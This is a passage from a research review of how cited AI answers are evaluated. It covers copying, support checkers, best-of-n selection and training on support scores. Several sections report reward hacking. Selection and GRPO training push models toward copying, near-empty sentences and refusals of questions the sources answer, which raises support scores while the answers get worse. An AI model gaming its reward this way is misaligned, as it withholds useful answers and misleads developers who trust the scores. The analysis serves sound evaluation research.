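Copying could raise scores because it prevents mistakes or because automatic checkers are biased against new wording. There is good evidence that it prevents mistakes. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, penalised a trained summarisation model, as it wrote, for matching long runs of words in the article, without changing the model itself. People judged 91.2% of its sentences factual without the penalty and 76.7% under the heaviest one. Part of the drop may come from forcing the model away from the wording it would otherwise have produced, but the judges were human, so an automatic checker's bias cannot explain it.

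Models that reword their sources equally can differ widely in how factual they are, depending on their training data. Dreyer and colleagues estimated how factual each model would be at a score of 50% on their measure of rewording. A model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles would reach 84.4%, and one trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with very loosely worded summaries, would reach 56.7%.

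There is some evidence for the other explanation too. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that automatic measures of faithfulness agreed much less with human judges on heavily reworded summaries, and that the judges also agreed less with one another. On sentences from one model, an average of 95% of annotators sided with the majority when the model was trained on CNN and Daily Mail, compared with 70% when it was trained on XSum. A low support score on reworded text therefore reflects both more errors and less reliable judging.

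Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single score that takes copying into account:

adjusted score = (2 × factuality + rewording) / 3

The adjusted score combines factuality with rewording, which runs from 0 for text that matches the source throughout to 1 for text that shares no wording with it. A system that loses one point of factuality has to gain two points of rewording to keep the same score. Among five models tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the one that copied most had the highest factuality, at 92.5%, but ranked third on the adjusted score. A model with 91.2% factuality and more rewording ranked first.

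This formula is easier to apply than a curve, since it needs no control models, but it suits cited answers poorly because it rewards rewording for its own sake. If we measure rewording by the uncopied share of the text, System A scores 67 and System B scores about 75. A third system that copied nothing and had a support score of 70% would score 80 and beat both, even though three in ten of its statements would lack support. The curve avoids this problem because it gives no credit for low copying alone.

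### Scoring correctness apart from citations

In ALCE, Gao and colleagues guard against copying by scoring correctness and fluency separately from citation recall and precision. Correctness measures how much of a reference answer the system's answer contains. For factual questions, a program checks whether the system's answer contains the expected short answers as exact strings. For explanatory questions from Reddit, a language model breaks a human answer into three claims, and an entailment model checks whether the system's answer contains each one. ALCE scores fluency with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human writing.

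To test whether copying could do well on the benchmark, Gao and colleagues scored two shortcuts that involve no writing. One returns the whole best-matching passage and cites it. The other returns only the first two sentences of that passage.

| Answers to the factual questions | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Best-matching passage, copied whole | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
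| First two sentences of that passage | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Both shortcuts beat ChatGPT by about 25 points on citation recall, and detecting both requires checking fluency as well as correctness. The two-sentence answers do badly only on correctness and are slightly more fluent than ChatGPT's. The whole passage does badly on fluency but scores only about five points below ChatGPT on correctness. That is level with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which scored 35.2 when it wrote its own answers from five passages.

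A passage copied whole can be detected by its low fluency score, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its length. The passages are 100 words long, while the human answers average 65. They also warn that MAUVE, the fluency metric, is sensitive to length and style, and they use it mainly as a sanity check. A system that copied a shorter extract, chosen to include the expected names and dates, might do well on all three scores.

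Copying does much worse on the explanatory questions, where the best-matching passage contained 3% of the reference claims and ChatGPT's answers contained 12%. One passage seldom covers everything a good explanation needs.

Measuring correctness therefore protects against copying only if no single passage contains the answer. In the plant example, if the reference answer were "fell by a quarter", the copied answer would get no credit and the reasoned answer would get full credit, however the checker scored the citations. But exact string matching would wrongly reject "fell by 25%". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE does not cover mathematical reasoning or questions that need several steps of inference, which are the cases where copied and reasoned answers differ most.

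### Word overlap as a rival to trained checkers

If a program that only counts shared words predicts human judgements of support as well as a trained checker does, the benchmark offers little evidence that the checker detects anything more than copying. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) made this comparison in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* with eight automatic scorers, using statements that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported.

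The figures below give the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported statement above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing would score 0.50. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's representations of their words. Unlike the entailment model and *MiniCheck*, it was not trained to judge support.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | *MiniCheck* |
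|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| VitaminC (short edited claims) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Word overlap comes within about five points of *MiniCheck* on three of the datasets and beats it on Stanford-GenSearch, which consists of annotations from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines. Grading those search engines by counting shared words would have worked about as well as using a trained checker.

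This does not prove that the supported statements were copies. Word overlap can also separate supported from unsupported statements when the unsupported ones cite pages about something else, because those pages share few words with them. In either case, the dataset cannot show whether a checker recognises a sound inference, because word overlap alone sorts the examples fairly well.

VitaminC is more demanding because small edits to its short claims can change whether the evidence supports them while leaving most of the words in place. Word overlap does only a little better than guessing, and the trained models do much better. They have clearly learned something beyond overlap, but spotting a changed detail is a different skill from recognising that a conclusion follows from two sources.

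No scorer came close to the best on every dataset. The entailment model was the most accurate of all eight on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA. Ding and colleagues also chose a scorer for each dataset by its average on three other datasets. On average, this was 0.17 worse than the best choice, while using *MiniCheck* throughout was only 0.04 worse.

Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to act as a judge, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets it was tested on. It avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the statements. The study grades individual statements, so it doesn't show whether a different scorer would change the ranking of whole systems. To find out, a developer would have to rescore the same answers with several checkers, and should include word overlap as one of them.

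### The case for quotation

Copied text may serve a reader better than anything the model could write. Quotation marks show exactly which words come from the source, and a program can confirm them by matching strings, without relying on a checker that might be wrong. Quoting a contract or a dosage instruction also removes the risk that a small change of wording will change the meaning.

The best evidence for this view comes from *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), which compared seven systems on 480 questions, including ordinary web searches, requests for medical advice, and questions that require facts from several sources. One system returned only extracts from the sources. In another, GPT-4 built its answer from direct quotations. In three more, GPT-4 rewrote that quoted answer. The paraphrased version kept all the information, the entailed version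 could leave out details and draw conclusions that followed from the quotations, and the abstractive version could add claims of its own. The last two systems were GPT-4 with citations added after it had written the answer, and Google's Gemini as of August and September 2024.

| Type of answer | Average length in words | Sentences without full support from citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 10% |
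| Paraphrased | 60 | 11% |
| Entailed | 33 | 15% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 24% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 57% |
| Gemini | 48 | 83% |

Annotators took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and about three times as long for a sentence from GPT-4 with citations added afterwards. They only had to check that a quotation kept its meaning from the source, but for a reworded sentence they also had to decide whether the new wording was faithful.

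Mistakes in quoted answers were also easier to see. About two-thirds of the unsupported sentences in them had no citation, which a reader notices at once. In the entailed answers, about two-thirds of the unsupported sentences had relevant citations that supported only part of the claim, which a reader discovers only by checking each source.

A quotation can still misrepresent its source. Worledge and colleagues found three faulty citations among the 1,383 in the quoted answers, all involving quotations taken out of context. One answer quoted a statement about property rights in India as fact, although the source listed it as an option in a multiple-choice question. String matching would have marked this citation as supported. Still, faulty citations were about ten times as common in the entailed answers, at 23 of 998.

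Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation where errors have serious consequences and the sources already say what the reader needs in a suitable form. For example, a system might find relevant passages in case law for a lawyer, who will draw the conclusions. Such a system should have a high copy share and should not be marked down for it.

When a question called for a conclusion, the quoted answers sometimes gave only the facts behind it. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave only each director's nationality, while the entailed answer began with "No" and named the two nationalities. Worledge and colleagues examined 40 quoted answers to such questions, all rated below the top for usefulness, and found that 21 gave the premises without the conclusion.

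On questions that needed facts from several sources, annotators found paraphrased answers no more useful than quoted ones. Only answers that could draw a conclusion were more useful. This is direct evidence against rewarding a low copy share for its own sake. Across all the questions, the entailed answers had about five percentage points more unsupported sentences than the quoted ones, a small drawback if the reader wanted a conclusion. Each entailed sentence took longer to verify, but the entailed answers had far fewer sentences, so the difference in verification time for a whole answer is probably smaller.

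Long and colleagues go beyond recommending quotation and train models to copy more. They first looked at six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more also invented less. Because it comes from only six models, this pattern has much the same weakness as the correlations from the search-engine audit, but they followed it with an experiment. They prompted models to write answers made largely of copied text, in some cases by selecting and reordering source sentences. They then trained a model to prefer the copied answers, using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The training data came from only 365 questions with their sources.

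On FaithEval, a test in which the supplied text contradicts common knowledge, the trained models beat the strongest alternatives by 12 to 25 percentage points. One reached 92.8%, while GPT-4o scored 47.5%. A model passes this test by repeating the text's claims even when they are false, so the result is stronger evidence of adherence to the source than of good judgement. Long and colleagues warn that their method could make a model reproduce incorrect or biased source material word for word.

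Average accuracy also rose on questions whose sources were accurate, from 90.3% to 95.7%. One model improved from 71.2% to 91.9% on questions that required several steps of reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that a model that copies more must reason less.

The training data helps explain this. When the correct answer was known, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the best copied response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. The model therefore learned to copy the evidence and then give the right answer. Training on a support score would not have taught it the second step, because copied evidence gets full marks without a conclusion.

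## Picking the best of several answers by support

Best-of-*n* selection samples *n* answers from a model and shows the reader only the one with the highest support score, or one picked at random if several tie. Because sampling is partly random, one answer may quote a passage while another compares two passages. The selected answers may contain far more copying than the model's typical output, even though selection doesn't change the model or how often it copies.

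### A worked case

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers consist of copied sentences and 70% consist of authored ones. Every answer has five sentences. The checker passes each copied sentence with probability 0.95 and each authored sentence with probability 0.60, independently of the others.

A copied answer then gets a perfect score with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, and an authored answer with probability 0.60⁵ = 0.078. Among answers with a perfect score, the copied share is

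(0.3 × 0.774) / (0.3 × 0.774 + 0.7 × 0.078) = 0.81

About 29% of samples have a perfect support score, so a handful of samples will usually include at least one. As the number of samples *n* grows, the chosen answer becomes a random pick from the perfect ones, and 81% of those are copied.

| Samples (*n*) | Average support score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 30% |
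| 2 | 84% | 47% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 99% | 77% |
| 16 | 100% | 81% |
| 64 | 100% | 81% |

Picking the best of four samples by support raises the support score by 23 points and more than doubles the copied share. Anyone who saw only the score would conclude that the system had become much more careful.

This result depends heavily on the assumed answer length and on the assumption that sentences pass or fail independently. A perfect score requires every sentence to pass, so longer answers widen the gap. With ten sentences, 98% of the perfect answers would be copied. If all the sentences in an answer passed or failed together, the figure would be only 40%. Real answers probably fall somewhere in between, since a model that misreads a passage may get several sentences wrong at once.

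The case also assumes answers of a fixed length, whereas a real model's answers vary. A two-sentence authored answer gets a perfect score 36% of the time, compared with 8% for a five-sentence one, so selection favours short answers as well as copied ones.

A less biased checker would only partly help. Suppose the sources support 80% of the authored sentences, and the checker wrongly rejects a quarter of those, which gives the pass rate of 0.60. Correcting that fault raises the pass rate to 0.80 and lowers the copied share of perfect answers from 81% to 50%. The share is still above 30% because one authored sentence in five lacks support, and a good checker should reject it. Selection would stop favouring copied answers only if authored sentences were as reliable as copied ones.

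The gap in this example is also wider than those measured in practice. In samples from a 9-billion-parameter model, Pham and colleagues' checker passed 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of authored ones on factual questions. On explanatory questions, it passed 97.0% of copied sentences and 76.1% of authored ones. With those rates and the other assumptions unchanged, the copied share would level off at 44% for factual questions and 59% for explanatory ones.

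### The usual bound on the shift

Researchers describe how far selection moves the answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the chosen answers have the same distribution as the model's ordinary samples, and it grows as the two distributions separate. The usual formula for best-of-*n* selection, with natural logarithms, is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This gives 0.64 for four samples and 3.17 for 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with *n*.

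Support scores behave much the same way because many answers tie at 100%. In the worked case, the divergence levels off at 1.25, well below the bound for 64 samples. Drawing more samples after that changes nothing unless the developer breaks ties with a finer score, such as the checker's estimated probabilities.

The bound on divergence limits the size of the shift but not its direction. Picking from four samples keeps the divergence below 0.64, yet in the worked case it is enough to make most of the chosen answers copies. Developers like a small divergence because it suggests that the model has kept its abilities, but it doesn't rule out a shift toward copying.

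### What experiments have measured

Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four models on four datasets. Picking the answer with the highest support score raised the copy share for every model on every dataset. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more tended to score higher, so differences between questions cannot explain the result.

They don't report how large the increase was, and they kept *n* at eight. No published study seems to have tracked copy share as *n* rises, or counted how many inferred claims selection discards. Experiments therefore support the direction of the effect, but its growth with *n* is inferred from arithmetic and related experiments. Measuring that growth would take little compute. A developer could sample 64 answers to each question once, work out which answer would win for every smaller *n*, and record its copy share and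 number of inferred claims beside its support score.

One of those related results comes from ALCE, where Gao and colleagues picked the best of four ChatGPT answers by citation recall.

| Questions and method | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, one answer | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Factual, best of four | 84.8 | 40.2 | 77.0 |
| Explanatory, one answer | 51.1 | 12.0 | 57.2 |
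| Explanatory, best of four | 69.3 | 11.4 | 56.1 |

Selecting the best-supported answer raised citation recall by 11 points on the factual questions and 18 on the explanatory ones, but hardly changed correctness. On a third set, where the answer is a list of names, recall rose by less than a point. Human ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between the systems compared.

Part of the gain in automatically measured recall came from picking answers that the checker had scored too highly. In the sample that people also judged, automatic recall on factual questions rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. On explanatory questions, automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9.

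Human judges can catch that kind of error, but they cannot detect copying by judging support, because they will also agree that a source supports a sentence copied from it. The gain they confirmed could have come from more careful writing, more copying, or both. Gao and colleagues did not report copy share for the chosen answers, and their correctness measures are based on expected facts, so the scores might not fall when an answer loses a conclusion.

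### When more samples make answers worse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* applies the "winner's curse" to best-of-*n* selection. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the more answers a system samples, the more likely the highest score is to overstate the chosen answer's quality. The gap between human and automatic recall in ALCE fits this pattern.

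Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. They worked with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the people. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate its judgements, used these to pick answers, and then scored the winners with the original. As *n* grew, the original model's score for the winners rose at first and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curve:

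*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *R* is the gain in true quality, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The formula was chosen using data for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions were then tested for up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if quality peaked at four samples, the gain would be gone by about 34 samples. This calculation uses the standard expression for the divergence, so it does not apply directly to a support score on which many answers tie. With many ties, the divergence levels off, and any decline in quality should level off too.

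Random error alone might not make true quality decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if a score is the true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing answers with higher scores still raises true quality, but by less than the score rises. A preference for copying differs from random error because it biases every selection in the same direction.

In the worked case, suppose the checker judges every sentence correctly and an authored answer has a value equal to the share of its sentences that are supported. A copied answer has a fixed value that depends on how much the reader needed a conclusion.

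| Samples (*n*) | Average worth if a copied answer is worth 1 | If it is worth 0.5 | If it is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

A reader who wants quotations benefits from more samples until the score levels off. If a copied answer is worth half as much, two to four samples are best, and choosing from more loses some of the gain. If it is worth only 0.4 times as much, the best of eight is worse than a single answer taken at random. The support score rises in all three cases, so the developer cannot use it to determine which one applies.

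*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can therefore search for the best *n*.

The paper also tests a softer rule, which picks each answer with probability proportional to *e*<sup>λ × score</sup>. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-*n* selection, and λ = 0 gives a random choice. In one simulation, the score was misleading only for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the top score.

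In the worked case, λ = 5 makes an answer with no failed sentences 2.7 times as likely to win as an answer with one. With many samples, the copied share still rises, but it levels off at 61% instead of 81%. Average worth in the middle column is 0.62 instead of 0.60.

Softer selection had mixed results in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

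*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, for which the reward model's estimate is less certain. On school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-*n* selection first improved accuracy and then reduced it as *n* grew. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving.

A penalty for uncertainty seems poorly suited to preventing parroting. A checker's high confidence in a copied sentence is justified, because the source does support it. An inferred claim is more likely to look unusual, so the penalty could make selection favor copying even more.

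### A scorer that learned from preferences

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter system from DeepMind, used a broader score. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) sent each question to Google Search, showed the model one of the resulting documents at a time, and sampled answers. Each answer consisted of a claim and a supporting quotation. The software forced the quotation to match the document exactly but did not restrict the wording of the claim.

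A separate 7-billion-parameter model then scored the answers. It was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers, mainly to predict which one people preferred. It was also trained to predict whether an answer was both "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince a reader that the whole claim was true.

The figures below show how often people judged an answer both supported and plausible. Natural Questions consists mostly of short factual questions, while ELI5 questions require explanations.

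| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| The same model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| The same model, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Selection added 30 points on Natural Questions and brought the system close to the 83.5% scored by reference answers with human-chosen evidence. These gains are large even for test sets of only 115 and 121 questions.

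Readers favoured the model less on ELI5. When Menick and colleagues compared the reinforcement-learning model's best of 64 answers with top-rated Reddit answers that included links, people preferred the model's answer 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half. The margin of error was about seven points, so the two could be equally good. Raters often judged an answer more by its structure than its content, and the model's claims were shorter on average than the Reddit answers.

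A scorer trained on preferences can give a lower score to a well-supported answer that does not help, which may limit parroting but does not rule it out. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that has them there, repeating a line from a web page of strawberry facts almost word for word. Raters judged the answer supported but not plausible.

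Menick and colleagues also varied the number of samples. Returns diminished as the number grew, and on ELI5 the reinforcement-learning model's share of plausible answers fell. That model did best with 16 samples rather than 64. This looks like over-optimisation, although the test is too small to be sure where the peak was. The fall in plausibility also doesn't measure copying, since an answer can be implausible because it is off-topic or incoherent.

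GopherCite's answer format puts some inferred claims at a disadvantage, however good the scorer is. GopherCite can attach only one quotation to an answer, and raters had to mark a claim as unsupported if they needed any further information. A conclusion such as "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" would be marked unsupported if the emissions and output figures came from separate documents. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that some claims need several pieces of evidence, or an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

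On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, many of GopherCite's answers were supported but untrue. People judged 59.3% of its best-of-16 answers supported and plausible but only 22.4% truthful. The original language model, which answered without quotations, was truthful 31.0% of the time. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A reader can infer that an energy drink does not make people grow wings, but that answer would have been hard to support with a quotation because few pages state it. There are no TruthfulQA results for single samples, so picking the best of 16 may not have caused the low truthfulness score.

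### Selecting citations and keeping the text

Selection cannot make an answer copy more from its sources if every candidate has the same wording. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write an answer once, then sampled ten possible sets of citations for each statement. The system chose among these sets without changing the statements.

The score comes from the model's own probabilities. If *r* is a statement, *C* all the source text and *E* the cited sentences, the score is

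log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

A citation scores well if the model would probably have written the statement from the cited sentences alone, and would probably not have written it without them. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten samples raised citation F1, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5 across five sets of questions about long documents. The ten samples contained only about five different candidates on average, which limited the choice.

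This method can suit a conclusion that rests on several sources. In one example, a statement drew on three sentences of a government report. The model's first set of citations missed one of them and included an irrelevant sentence, while the winning set cited exactly those three. For the conclusion about emissions per unit, citing both sources should score higher than citing one, because the model is unlikely to reach the conclusion from either alone. But the method can only improve the citations that readers use to check what the model wrote. It cannot correct a false statement or add a missing conclusion.

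The citations were the only thing that could vary, and selection still made them longer. Their average length grew from 83.5 to 93.4 tokens (words or parts of words), even though Chuang and colleagues excluded most sets longer than 384 tokens. Without that limit, the average reached 121.9 tokens.

Training on the chosen citations made the problem worse. The chosen sets tended to be longer than the originals, so a model could learn to write longer citations instead of better ones. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the originals until the lengths matched. Without that step, the trained model's citations averaged 152.9 tokens. Its citation precision on questions needing facts from several documents was 62.9%, compared with 82.3% with balanced lengths.

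## Training on support: how models learn to copy, and a reward that discourages it

Training on a support score, unlike best-of-*n* selection, can make the model itself copy more. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues tested this by training four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with the share of supported sentences as the reward. They tried the usual remedies, then designed a reward that credits only the sentences a model writes itself.

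### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie inside runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Every other sentence is authored. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, *s*<sub>c</sub> the share of copied sentences that have support, and *s*<sub>a</sub> the same share for authored ones. The support score is then

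*R* = ρ*s*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − ρ)*s*<sub>a</sub> = *s*<sub>a</sub> + ρ(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>)

As long as copied sentences are supported more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model raises its score each time it copies a sentence instead of writing one.

RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported text, gives realistic values without relying on a checker. Across 131,087 sentences, people found errors in 1.9% of the copied ones and 12.2% of the authored ones. An answer with no copied sentences would therefore score 87.8% on average, and a fully copied one 98.1%. In a five-sentence answer, replacing one authored sentence with a copied one adds about two points. The model would have to make a sixth fewer errors across all five sentences to gain as much by writing more carefully, and 84% fewer to match the fully copied answer.

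Some of that higher score is deserved, since copying prevents errors. But that accuracy comes from the source text, and the score rises even if the sentences the model writes itself are no more accurate than before.

The score also favors similarity to the source in text that doesn't count as copied. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by how closely they resembled a sentence in the passages. Their checker passed 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third. Training a model on this score therefore rewards it for staying close to the source's wording even when it paraphrases.

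### How GRPO spreads credit over an answer

The experiments used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method of reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of answers to each question, eight in this case, and each answer gets an advantage that compares its score with the group's:

*A* = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every word in the answer gets the same advantage, so each sentence is rewarded or penalized according to the whole answer.

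Suppose a group has only two answers. The first has two supported authored sentences and one copied sentence, so it scores 100%. The second has two supported authored sentences and one unsupported sentence, so it scores 67%. The advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely. The second answer would also have scored 100% without its unsupported sentence, so the model can raise its score by writing less.

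To see how often this happens, Pham and colleagues looked at which sentences in real samples GRPO would make more or less likely. GRPO wouldn't change the likelihood of about a third of the sentences, because the answers containing them scored exactly the group average.

| Type of sentence | Made more likely, among those changed |
|---|---|
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Authored and supported, saying more than the question | 75.5% |
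| Vacuous | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 20.7% |

Good authored sentences do slightly better than copied ones in this comparison, but copying is still safer because a model cannot choose to write only sentences that turn out to have support. If we pool the supported and unsupported authored sentences, leaving out vacuous ones, GRPO would make 61% of those it changed more likely, compared with 72% of the copied ones.

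### What the trained models wrote

The main test used Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions in ALCE. The model was prompted to answer in its own words. In the results below, exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text, and the vacuous share is the percentage of supported authored sentences that the question alone would support.

| Training | Support score | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
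|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

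Plain GRPO brought the support score close to its maximum, but the answers became much worse. By the end of training, 81% of them contained no authored sentence. The loss of expected answers was probably due more to the shorter length than to the copying, because the DPO model also copied more but kept most of its length and lost only about four points of exact match. Answers became shorter and more copied because the score is a share, so a single safe sentence scores as high as a complete answer.

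Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, learned to copy less and write sentences with almost no content. After plain GRPO, its copy share had fallen from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers averaged about eight words. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its support score reached 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Training on support therefore favours whatever the checker is least likely to reject, which isn't always copied text.

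A KL penalty charges the model for moving away from the model it started as. On Qwen3.5-9B it held copying at the original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. In theory, training on a reward *R* with a KL penalty of strength β leads towards a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

π<sub>0</sub>(answer) × *e*<sup>*R*/β</sup>

where π<sub>0</sub> is the probability under the original model. This is the softer selection rule from best-of-*n* sampling, with λ = 1/β. Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04, so λ is 25. If the original model was equally likely to give two answers, one with 100% support and one with 80%, the first would become about 150 times as likely as the second. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the exact factor would differ in practice. Pham and colleagues argue from the formula that a stronger penalty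 would only shrink the shortcut and the gain in support together. That seems right, but they did not test other strengths besides zero.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copy share from the score. The multiple equals the gap between *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub>, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported, because even if every other answer had a perfect score, the refusals would have needed to average about 88% for the overall score to reach 92%. A sentence saying that the passages do not contain the answer is short and original, and it seldom fails the check.

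This collapse was worst on Qwen3.5-9B. The copy penalty led it to refuse an average of 80% of questions across five datasets, compared with 28% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two Llama models refused only 7% to 8%, but their answers became shorter. Across all four models, 47% of the refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part, according to the judge model.

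Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, and here the preferred answer was the one with more support. The model copied more after training even when the copy shares in each pair differed by no more than two percentage points, so the preference for support was apparently enough to increase copying.

### Whether other training runs also lead to copying

Earlier evidence is mixed. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward combined the log-probability that the article entailed the summary with a KL penalty. The share of summaries that passed the entailment model rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and the share that people judged fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%.

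The model copied only slightly more. The share of its words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the runs of matching words remained very short. Raters also found the summaries better at capturing the important points. On this task, training on entailment made the summaries both more accurate and more useful.

However, the summaries contained less detail, and their average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from a separate training run with a stronger KL penalty. The verdicts on these summaries had changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for astronauts who had landed in Florida. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries about half as long as the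 reference ones.

One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces. The BBC summariser had learned from loosely worded summaries and seldom wrote long copied passages, while nearly 40% of the words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers were copied before training began. Nobody has tested this explanation. Larger models may also be less prone to collapse, since the outputs of Roit and colleagues' 770-million and 11-billion-parameter models stayed close to their full length under the same settings. But Qwen3.5-9B, which is almost as large as the 11-billion-parameter model, collapsed without a KL penalty.

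*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* studies cited answers closer to those that search assistants write. The researchers first taught Llama-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, then trained it with equal rewards for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. On the ASQA questions, citation recall rose from 74.8% to 77.8%, precision from 68.0% to 76.3%, and correctness from 35.6% to 40.1%. On explanatory questions, recall rose by 11 points while correctness fell by half a point.

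The researchers noticed that the answers had become more "extractive", which agrees with Pham and colleagues' result, but they did not report a copy share. In a separate comparison, they removed the correctness reward. The share of expected items in the answers then fell from 17.5% to 12.6% on questions whose answer is a list, and by less than a point on the other two sets. Rewarding correctness therefore helped to preserve content, but mostly where the answer was a list.

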